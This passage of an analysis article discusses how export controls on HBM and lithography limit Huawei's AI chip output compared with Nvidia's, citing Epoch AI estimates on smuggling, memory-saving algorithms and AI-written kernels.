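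### What this means for rules on access to chips

Export controls aim to limit both the number of chips China can make and the performance of each. Epoch AI's figures suggest that limits on HBM do most to hold down Huawei's output in 2026. By 2028, when China makes more of its own memory, lithography controls should matter more, because they limit the computing power Huawei can pair with each gigabyte of memory.

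Evading export controls would help Huawei, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that this would cost more than $40 billion and considers smuggling on that scale implausible. New algorithms that need less memory bandwidth could also weaken the controls by letting Huawei use more of the memory China already makes, though Nvidia would benefit from them too.

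AI design tools alone do little to weaken export controls, because a better design doesn't give Huawei EUV machines or HBM. AI-written software may weaken them more. Agents that quickly write good kernels for a new chip, as OpenAI's did for Jalapeño, could help Huawei and its customers get more from the Ascend chips they already have. If Huawei's and Nvidia's chips started at the same percentage of their peak performance, and Huawei alone doubled that percentage, its useful output in 2026 would rise from about 4 percent of Nvidia's to about 8 percent.
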